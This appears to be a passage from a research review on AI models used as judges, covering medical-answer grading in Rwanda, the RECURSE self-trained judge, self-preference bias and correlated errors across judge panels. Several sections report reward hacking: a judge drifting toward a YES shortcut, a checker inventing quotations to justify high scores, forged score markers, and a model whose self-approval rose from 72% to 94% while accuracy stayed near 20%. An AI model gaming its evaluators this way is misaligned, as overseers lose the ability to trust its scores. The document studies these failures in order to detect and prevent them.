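Different counting methods may explain much of the disagreement. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified the most-cited websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work. Wikipedia often links to scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive. These links count as academic only when each work is classified. The two studies also covered different articles, and Grokipedia may have changed in the year between them.

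Both studies describe where the encyclopedias get their information, which is only indirect evidence of accuracy, since a blog post can be more accurate than a journal article. In a more direct test, specialists would check statements from both encyclopedias against original documents without knowing where each statement came from. Grokipedia's citations are also an incomplete guide to its sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, although it had adapted much of its text from Wikipedia.

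Grokipedia may have improved Wikipedia indirectly. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite Leung and Strumpf, who studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that people edited a page more after a Grokipedia version appeared. The increase was larger where the two versions differed more. Editors may have used the differences as a list of things to check, much as the specialists in Huang and colleagues' experiment used the agent's verdicts.

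### Judging medical answers in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) examined a kind of checking that depends on local conditions as well as published facts. Community health workers in Rwanda submitted questions they might ask when they need help with a patient, and language models and Rwandan clinicians answered them. Six clinicians from a district hospital and five AI judges then evaluated 524 pairs of questions and answers.

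Two clinicians separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, missing information, possible harm and understanding of the local context. They then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. An AI judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'.

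Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single judge and matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. A weighted panel of judges matched them on five. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight.

Even the four matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test compares average scores. A judge could pass it by scoring some answers too high and others too low. For answers that both had scored, agreement averaged 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

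The judges' clearest failure was on demographic bias, which covers unfair assumptions about a patient's age, gender, race, ethnicity or social class. Almost all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians found bias in some answers. Combining the judges into a panel could not help, because they all missed the same bias.

Williams and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the clinicians' knowledge of the setting. An answer can be medically correct and still recommend a test that a rural clinic cannot run, or a hospital visit that the patient cannot afford. Williams and colleagues suggest that giving a model Rwandan clinical guidelines and examples of good scoring might narrow the gap. But many poorer countries have no comprehensive guidelines, so some of what a judge needs to know may never have been written down. Lack of local knowledge also explains only part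 of the differences, because the judges did not fail in the same way on the criterion for local context.

The clinicians favoured answers written by people, and this bias was stronger than any AI judge's bias towards answers from its own family of models. The study shows where the judges differ from these local doctors, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might differ because it is closer to the truth, and that nobody can test this without an objective standard of correctness.

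How specific the criteria are also seems to matter. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those from HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria they examined. For each HealthBench case, doctors had written specific requirements, such as naming the right drug and dose, and the judge only had to decide whether the answer met them. In Rwanda, the judges applied general criteria to every case. Doctors who decide in advance what a good answer must contain have already made many of the clinical judgments.

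Each evaluation cost $9.17 from a clinician and about 12 cents from Claude, a 75-fold difference. At Claude's price, health services could monitor a medical chatbot continuously, which few could afford to have doctors do. But more evaluations won't reveal demographic bias if the judge never notices it. Williams and colleagues think panels of AI judges might be good enough to screen out plainly unsuitable models, but that it is too early to replace the clinicians.

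A health service could have Claude evaluate 1,000 answers and clinicians evaluate 100 of them for about $1,040, compared with $9,170 for clinicians to evaluate all 1,000. The clinicians would need to choose at least some of their 100 answers at random, because Claude would not mark an answer down for demographic bias alone.

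## A judge trained on its own assessments

Developers usually train a judge on verdicts from people or from a stronger model. Human verdicts are expensive, and the developer of a leading model has no stronger one to use. Researchers have therefore tried training a judge on its own verdicts.

Meta and its university partners published three early versions of this approach in 2024. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer requests, score its own answers out of five and learn to prefer the ones it had scored highest. Initial training on human examples raised the share of answer pairs that the model ranked the same way as people from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training then raised it to 81.7%, and Yuan and colleagues expected further gains to level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, in which the same model compared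 its own judgments and learned from the better ones. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question, then write a good answer to a slightly different one. Because the second answer was a poor reply to the original question, the pair was already labelled, and the judge learned to tell the better answer from the worse.

In *RECURSE* (August 2026), Liu, Zhuang and colleagues from Zhejiang University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained a judge whose entire reward came from a copy of itself. The judge in DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, had first learned from expert scores.

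### How RECURSE works

The judge grades open-ended work against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. It sees the request, an answer and the criteria, and gives a verdict of YES or NO on each criterion. One request is to find the number of paths across a grid, with every sentence beginning with "highway" and hyphens joining the sentences. The answer began every sentence with "highway" but didn't join them with hyphens, so the correct verdicts on those two criteria are YES and NO.

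Each training step has four parts:

1. The judge evaluates the same answer eight times, each time writing out its reasoning and a YES or NO for every criterion.
2. A copy of the model, known as the checker, reads each evaluation and gives it a score from 0 to 4, depending on how many verdicts seem right and how clear the reasoning is.
3. Training makes the evaluations with higher scores more likely and those with lower scores less likely.
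4. The checker receives the judge's new weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

Despite its name, the checker is a language model and has none of a formal checker's guarantees.

Only the differences between the eight scores affect the training. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the scores are 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The best evaluations then count as +1.41, the worst as −1.41 and the rest as 0. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that task, even if the score is perfect.

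Liu and colleagues also had to block a crude form of cheating. The checker puts its final score between special markers, so a judge could give itself a 4 by writing those markers in its evaluation. The system rejects any evaluation that contains the markers.

### The YES shortcut

In an earlier design, the checker answered YES or NO as well. It was asked of each criterion whether the judge had decided it correctly, and the reward was the share of YES answers. Liu and colleagues compared the two designs between steps 10 and 100 of training:

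| | YES/NO checker | Checker with a 0–4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.484 → 0.656 |
| Accuracy on hard criteria | 0.729 → 0.730 | 0.724 → 0.787 |
| Share of YES verdicts | 0.730 → 0.791 | 0.707 → 0.695 |

With the YES/NO checker, the reward rose by half while accuracy stayed the same. The judge and the checker shared the same weights and answer format, so training that made the model more likely to write YES as a judge also made it more likely to write YES as a checker. This could raise the reward without improving the model's judgments.

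The paper describes the problem with an equation:

S = aU + bB + ε

S is the checker's score, U the true quality of the judge's reasoning and B the model's general tendency to write YES. The weights a and b determine how strongly U and B affect the score, and ε is random error. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If U stays at 0.5 while B rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.46 to 0.66 even though the reasoning hasn't improved.

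The equation does not explain how the shortcut spreads. A bias that raised all eight scores equally would disappear when the method subtracted their average, so training would not reinforce it. For the shortcut to spread, evaluations with more YES verdicts must score higher than others in the same group. This would happen if the checker tended to repeat the YES it had just read, and Liu and colleagues describe such copying. But they did not measure a or b, so the equation can describe the failure but not estimate its size.

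*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) helps explain why a small bias can grow so quickly. It studied models that earn rewards for agreeing with their own most common answer. Every problem reinforces a tendency that shifts all answers in the same direction, while a skill specific to one problem is reinforced only by that problem. Cancelling the shared tendency prevented training from collapsing, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

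Something similar had happened in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, but with high scores instead of YES. When the model compared two of its judgments of the same answer, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. The researchers trained the judge for only two of the four rounds.

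RECURSE instead had the checker give a single score from 0 to 4, so that a habit of writing YES no longer translates directly into reward. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. The reward rose more with the YES/NO checker (by 0.233, compared with 0.172), so anyone choosing by reward alone would have picked the wrong design. Labels from outside the training loop were needed to show which judge was becoming more accurate.

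The change of format may not explain all of the improvement, because the new instructions also describe what each of the five scores means and ask for an assessment of the whole evaluation. These additions could also have made the checker more accurate. The accuracy figures in this comparison don't fit the main results, where the same model starts at 60.8% on the hard criteria and never exceeds 75.9% at the reported checkpoints. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the figures are useful only for comparing the two designs.

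### Better on one test and worse on the others

Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights. Liu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps and chose the version from step 130 as the best:

| Test | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard validation set (%) | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| Full validation set (%) | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
| HealthBench (%) | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
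| RubricBench (%) | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| CheckEval (correlation) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| ProfBench (%) | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |

The hard validation set has 100 prompts with about 250 difficult criteria, and people verified the correct verdicts. The full set uses the same prompts with all their criteria. A sample of HealthBench tests whether the judge's verdicts match those of most doctors. RubricBench tests whether the judge picks the better of two answers, CheckEval compares its marks for news summaries with human ratings, and ProfBench covers professional tasks with about 29 criteria each.

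By step 130 the judge had improved on all six. Over the next 70 steps it gained another 2.2 points on the hard set and got worse at everything else. On CheckEval and ProfBench it finished below where it had started.

The hard set is a poor guide to general ability because it resembles the training material and leaves out the easier criteria. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the full set, which uses the same 100 prompts, so the decline was not limited to unfamiliar subjects such as medicine. A judge that had become too strict would produce this pattern, since it would catch more subtle failures but also reject answers that plainly met a simple requirement. The published YES rates stop at step 100, so this explanation remains a guess. Models labelled the full set, so the judge may have lost some accuracy by disagreeing with their mistakes, but it also agreed less often with the doctors on HealthBench.

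Meanwhile, the checker's average error on the 0–4 scale fell from 1.64 to 1.03 by step 130, then rose to 1.32. Liu and colleagues found that late in training, the checker gave mediocre evaluations a 3 or 4 and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. When most of the eight evaluations get the same high score, the scores provide little training signal, and the remaining differences between them are less reliable.

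This misleading rise on the hard set appeared in only one of the three trained models. After the chosen checkpoint, accuracy on the hard set fell from 61.1% to 59.6% for Google's Gemma-4-E4B and from 77.0% to 75.6% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B. An appendix suggests that Gemma followed the same pattern as the 9B model, but these figures contradict it. Qwen3.6-27B scored higher on RubricBench at the end of training than at its chosen checkpoint (81.9% against 80.6%), so later training does not always make a judge worse on outside tests.

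As with RECURSE, the gains of the judge that Wang and colleagues trained depended on the choice of test. Over five rounds, its score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better answer, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Its agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench started at 77.8% and stayed between 77.5% and 79.0%.

### Deciding when to stop

Neither the reward nor accuracy on the hard set revealed the decline, so Liu and colleagues devised an index that also tracks the checker's error. A is the judge's accuracy on the hard set. For each evaluation, S is the checker's score and T is the score it should have given, which is four times the share of verdicts the judge got right. The checker's error, e, is the average absolute difference between S and T, divided by 4 to put it between 0 and 1.

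Training depends on the difference between the scores of two evaluations, i and j. The error in that difference cannot exceed the sum of the two separate errors:

|(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) − (Tᵢ − Tⱼ)| ≤ |Sᵢ − Tᵢ| + |Sⱼ − Tⱼ|

For example, suppose two evaluations deserve 4 and 3 but the checker gives them 3 and 4. Each score is off by one point, the difference is off by two, and the worse evaluation earns the higher reward. After dividing by 4, the average error in a difference is therefore at most 2e. Adding the judge's own error rate, 1 − A, gives a total between 0 and 3. Dividing that total by 3 and subtracting it from 1 turns it into an index where higher is better:

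V = 1 − ((1 − A) + 2e) / 3 = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

At step 130, A was 0.737 and the checker's average error was 1.03 points, so e was 1.03 / 4 = 0.2575. This gives

V = (0.737 + 2 × 0.7425) / 3 = 0.741

which matches the published 0.742 apart from rounding. At step 200, A had risen to 0.759, but e had risen to 0.33, and V was only 0.700. The index fell because the damage to the checker outweighed the judge's gain.

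The inequality is sound, but it only partially supports counting the checker's error twice. A checker that scored every evaluation one point too high would have an e of 0.25 and still get every difference right. The inequality also does not imply that the judge's error rate should be added to the total. The exact weight matters little, since Liu and colleagues found that any weight between 1.59 and 11.03 pointed to the same part of the training run.

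A more serious weakness is that T counts only correct verdicts, while the checker is also instructed to consider the reasoning. If a judge reaches the right verdicts by bad reasoning, a checker that deducts a point is following its instructions, but the index records an error. V therefore favours a checker that only counts correct verdicts, although the checker was meant to examine the reasoning behind them.

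Computing V requires the 100 human-verified prompts, because A and e both depend on knowing the correct verdicts. The system's own scores are therefore not enough to determine when to stop. The labels on those prompts are not entirely independent of AI, because a model proposed them before people verified them.

With so few prompts, the estimate of V at step 130 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.685 to 0.797. The starting value of about 0.60 is well below this range, which is good evidence that training helped. But the final value of 0.700 is inside it, so the interval does not establish that step 130 was better than step 200. Both values come from the same prompts, so an interval for their difference would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give one. Halving the interval's width would take about 400 prompts. The interval also reflects only the choice of prompts, and a second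 training run might peak at a different step.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the analysis leaving out a third of the prompts at a time, and the index still peaked at step 130 or 140. This is mildly reassuring, but any two of the three remaining sets had half their prompts in common. They also compared the index with choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on the hard set. For the 9B model, this would have meant using step 180, where the judge had improved on only two of the four outside benchmarks, compared with all four at step 130. For Gemma, both methods led to the same checkpoint.

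### Does the checker need to improve with the judge?

Liu and colleagues argue that the judge and checker have to improve together. They trained other versions of the 9B model with different sources of reward, and one that imitated about 17,000 judgments by stronger models. These are the scores at each version's selected checkpoint:

| Source of training signal | Hard set (%) | HealthBench (%) | RubricBench (%) | CheckEval |
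|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy updated at every step | 73.7 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 0.441 |
| Copy that never changes | 62.7 | 85.0 | 76.5 | 0.442 |
| Larger outside model (27B) | 73.1 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 0.471 |
| Agreement among the judge's own verdicts | 65.3 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 0.447 |
| Imitation of stronger models | 70.2 | 83.5 | 77.1 | 0.394 |

The updated copy clearly beat the unchanging one on the hard set and RubricBench. The evidence against the outside checker is much weaker. Liu and colleagues write that it "underperforms suite-wide", but it did better than the updated copy on RubricBench and CheckEval. Its one large failure was on HealthBench, where the judge it trained scored below the untrained model. On CheckEval, all three other reward sources did at least as well as the updated copy.

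The outside checker also made training more stable. Between the selected checkpoint and the end of the run, the judge trained with it lost 0.1 points on HealthBench, 0.5 on RubricBench and 0.012 on CheckEval, while the judge trained with the updated copy lost 3.0, 1.3 and 0.096. A developer who could not afford human labels to decide when to stop training might therefore prefer the outside checker. Keeping the checker fixed does not fully explain this stability, because the judge trained with the unchanging copy fell from 85.0% to 76.0% on HealthBench.

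Imitation did worse than the updated copy on every test in the table. Liu and colleagues think this is because a judge learns most from borderline answers, and a fixed collection of answers becomes too easy as the judge improves. But RECURSE also used a fixed collection of answers. The judge's evaluations of those answers changed during training, so a better explanation may be that the judge learned from its own mistakes. It also had more practice, with 51,200 evaluations over 200 steps (32 tasks per step and eight evaluations per task).

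The gains look more modest when the trained 9B judge is compared with a larger model. Without this training, Qwen3.6-27B scored 73.1% on the hard set, 85.5% on HealthBench and 78.6% on RubricBench, all within a point of the 9B judge. The larger model scored much higher on CheckEval, at 0.521. RECURSE also improved the larger model, by 3.9 points on the hard set and 1.1 on HealthBench.

The trained judge was also useful for training another model. Liu and colleagues had the 9B judge choose between pairs of answers and trained Qwen3.6-27B on its choices. The larger model's score on the GPQA science questions rose from 80.87% to 81.46%, whereas training on the untrained judge's choices lowered it to 79.02%. Its scores on two tests of following workplace rules and procedures rose by 1.63 and 2.37 points. The GPQA result is valuable because the questions have fixed answers that do not depend on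 the judge, but a gain of 0.59 points is small enough to be due to chance.

### Which parts of the loop were closed

Liu and colleagues call RECURSE a closed loop, and its reward comes entirely from the model being trained, but almost everything else came from outside. The prompts and criteria came from RubricHub, an existing collection, and models from several companies wrote most of the answers for the judge to evaluate. People devised the scoring scale and the rules against forged scores. The researchers used human-verified labels to choose which checkpoint to keep. Those labels also exposed the YES shortcut, which led to the current design. Under the strict definition, in which a closed loop uses no outside evidence, only the training between two checkpoints was closed.

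RECURSE is still a case of recursive self-improvement of evaluation, because each version of the evaluator produced the rewards that shaped the next. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call self-refinement bounded when a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended when it also changes the criteria for improvement. RECURSE lies near the boundary between the two, because its evaluator changed at every step while its criteria stayed fixed. The model could get better or worse at judging whether each sentence began with "highway", but it could not reject that criterion as pointless.

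The method in *RECURSE* differs less from earlier work than the paper suggests. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had already used a single model to answer the requests, judge the answers and compare the judgments, although it first trained that model on human rankings. A table in *RECURSE* wrongly lists an external frozen judge among Meta-Rewarding's requirements. RECURSE's more distinctive contributions are the separate format for the checker's score and the index that tracks when the checker starts to fail.

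### Related results and rival methods

Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the experiment. The team itself repeated it with Gemma and the larger Qwen model, but used the same training material.

Other work has found a similar rise and fall when models reward themselves for answering questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first this worked as well as training on correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, under every combination of settings tested. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found one exception, a small model specialised in mathematics, which remained stable on mathematical problems with majority voting. It collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for its own confidence instead. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*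 (Zhou, 2026), the share of a model's answers that a judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while only 20% were correct. These models were learning to answer questions rather than judge answers, so the results make RECURSE's late decline more believable but don't confirm its details.

Several rival methods use outside evidence during training. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for parts of a larger task. The model attempts the same part several times, an outside check determines which attempts succeeded, and the model is rewarded when its rubric ranks the successes above the failures. Without that check, the model could learn to write rubrics that overrate its own work. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses expert criteria to teach a judge how to reason. A copy of the judge is given the criteria and a label showing which of two answers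 each criterion favours, and the judge learns from the copy's better-informed evaluation.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) changes the criteria as the model that answers the questions improves, which RECURSE does not do. Models trained this way scored an average of 2.0 points higher than models trained with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1. No published study compares any of these three methods with RECURSE on the same tests, so it is unclear whether using outside evidence throughout training produces a better judge than using it only to decide when to stop.

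Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, would give any such judge less authority. Wahi spent months running systems that did work such as reviewing contracts and code, and that rewrote their own instructions to earn higher scores from a judge. Wahi catalogued eleven ways the scores went wrong. Rewriting the judge's rubric soon stopped helping, and the only reliable improvement came from requiring the judge to produce its output in a set order. RECURSE's largest improvement likewise came from changing the form of the checker's answer. Wahi's systems now treat the judge's verdict as advice and adopt a change only if it also passes fixed checks that the judge cannot override.

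## Judges that share the errors of what they judge

A judge that prefers its own answer to another model's may be biased, or its answer may be better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of AI judges, called the possible bias "self-enhancement bias" but had too little data to determine whether it existed.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by comparing answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

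Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model. It saw every pair twice, in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. Yang and colleagues compared two rates:

bias = (rate of choosing its own answer) − (rate of choosing an arbitrary answer when both came from other models)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and an arbitrary one in 43.4%, a bias of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own answers, with rates of 19.3% and 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) says self-preference arises because judges favour text they find predictable, and a model finds its own text the most predictable. That explanation doesn't fit the nine models that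 favoured other models' answers.

More capable models were not fairer. Thirteen of the 20 could pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more. Of those 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were near neutral. Yang and colleagues' further claim that stronger models often have a larger bias is less certain. Their published figures give a correlation of about 0.17 between models' skill at picking the better answer and their bias towards themselves, which could easily be chance with 20 models. The weakest judges also had little opportunity to show a bias. Llama-3.2-3B chose the same answer after the order was swapped in only about 1% of pairs, so its bias score is near zero because it was inconsistent, not because it was fair.

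The method has other weaknesses. Two AI judges decided which answers were equal in quality, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. As a check, three human experts grouped answers by quality, and their groups matched the AI scores on 79.8% of pairs, most of which were close calls. The comparison rate corrects for a judge's sensitivity to order but, contrary to Yang and colleagues' claim, not for its taste. A judge that scores bullet points highly and also writes in them would still appear to favour itself.

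*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models as judges of medical answers, including their own. All eight favoured their own answers, even those whose answers ranked among the worst. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The study did not control for answer quality, so favouritism may not explain the whole result. A model with a mistaken belief about a drug would include it in its answer and then approve the answer because of that same belief. A different judge would not help if it held the same belief.

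### Similar models and similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models make the same mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. If two independent models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they will both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so c_exp is 0.653. If the two models actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version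 of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its first choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark free-form answers from 39 models to the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

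The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84 across the judges. This is partly because better models resemble the judges more and deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They could not show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

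Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In a separate experiment, a stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection of models. It also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

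### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of items. If q is that error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and both judges are wrong on 1% of items. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 items:

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
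|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |

The first judge makes 100 errors in either case. An independent second judge disagrees with 90 of them, but a correlated one disagrees with only 45. If the verdicts are yes or no, two judges that are wrong about the same item agree. The correlated pair therefore agrees 91% of the time, compared with 82% for the independent pair, but 6.0% of its agreed verdicts are wrong, compared with 1.2%. Someone who used agreement as a sign of quality would choose the worse pair.

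An error correlation of 0.5 between AI judges is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A group of smaller open models had less correlated errors (0.20) but was right only 66% of the time.

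### Panels and mixed judges

The same reasoning extends to larger panels. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, this is 3 / 2.12, or 1.4 votes. Adding judges doesn't help much, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. Ignoring the correlation can also create false findings. In up to 28% of their simulated comparisons, counting every vote as independent evidence produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.

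*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

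The panel beat its best member on one of four tests, by 0.2 points, and lost to it on the other three by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Finding the best member requires labelled examples, though, so these results don't make a single judge the safer choice in practice. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

Choosing judges from different companies does little to reduce the errors they share. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 within Google's Gemini family and 0.42 between leading models from different companies.

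Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the number of votes the panel was worth on RewardBench rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority verdicts rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%, though it was worth only 1.4 votes, because its members were more accurate. The paper's introduction says the mixed panel had the highest accuracy, but this was true only on a second test, about safety. Adding different judges helps only if they are accurate enough, and a developer needs labels to check that.

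### Training against a shared weakness

Shared errors become more serious when a model trains on a judge's approval. Zhou had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer GSM8K arithmetic problems and judge its own answers without the answer key. Zhou then trained the model to make the answers it had approved more likely. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and used the answer key only to check the results.

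Approval rose from 72% to 94% in two rounds while accuracy stayed at about 20%, because the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead. Approval then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about three points, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused the inflation.

The YES shortcut in RECURSE came from a tendency that the judge and its checker shared because they were copies of one model. But judges from other companies also accepted many of the wrong answers in Zhou's study. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of them before training and 57% after, while Gemma-3-12B went from 76% to 92%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed. When Zhou used this unanimous approval as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges. A larger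 Qwen judge that was not used in training also accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

The size of the problem depends on how often the model is wrong. If a is its accuracy, w the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, the judge overstates accuracy by

(1 − a)w − am

A judge can overstate a model's accuracy by at most 1 − a, where a is the model's actual accuracy. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and in this experiment the gap was 73.5. When the model could reason freely and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 8.6 points. The outcome also varies between runs. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model, and in three of the runs the judge's approval rose without any gain in accuracy.

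Telling the judge to work out the answer for itself before checking hardly helped, as it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%, even though it could still see the model's answer. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. In another experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and Zhou trained the model with a reward for matching the judge's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy still did not improve.

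The judge could solve 93% of these problems, whereas the restricted model solved about 20%. That gap explains much of the success, and a developer testing a leading model may not have a judge that much stronger. In a coding experiment, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs. Writing a solution first reduced the overstatement from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it can't be used for essays.

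### Reference answers and tools

A reference answer gives a judge information it may lack. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that adding one to the judge's instructions helps only modestly on its own, and that the instructions also need to explain how to use it. Even then, the judge may not follow the reference. When researchers replaced reference answers with different ones in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead. That would be useful if the reference were wrong, like the answer key that gives 150 apples, but it makes a judge reject the correction when it shares a misconception with the model it grades.

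*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to tell reference answers from a model's answers, and keeps retraining it as the model improves. Models rewarded only by this judge matched or exceeded those trained on checkable answers in arithmetic, code and chemistry. Continued retraining makes a fixed weakness in the judge harder to exploit. On open-ended work, however, the judge rewards resemblance to the references. The trained model's grant abstracts fooled human experts better than leading models' abstracts did, but that doesn't show that the proposed research was better.

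Running code avoids the problem of shared beliefs. In Zhou's coding experiments, three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16.4% of the programs that failed the tests, 2.4 times the share expected if the judges' errors were independent. Running the tests caught all of these programs, by definition. The remaining risk is that the tests themselves are faulty, as they are for many tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

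Changing how a judge makes its choice has a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately on each of five qualities, then took the majority. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat. This method could make a judge less partial to its own style, but it doesn't give the judge any facts it lacks.

### Human graders

Human judges have biases too. In the Rwandan study, clinicians favoured human-written answers more strongly than any AI judge favoured answers from its own model family. A fair comparison therefore has to measure human and model errors in the same way.

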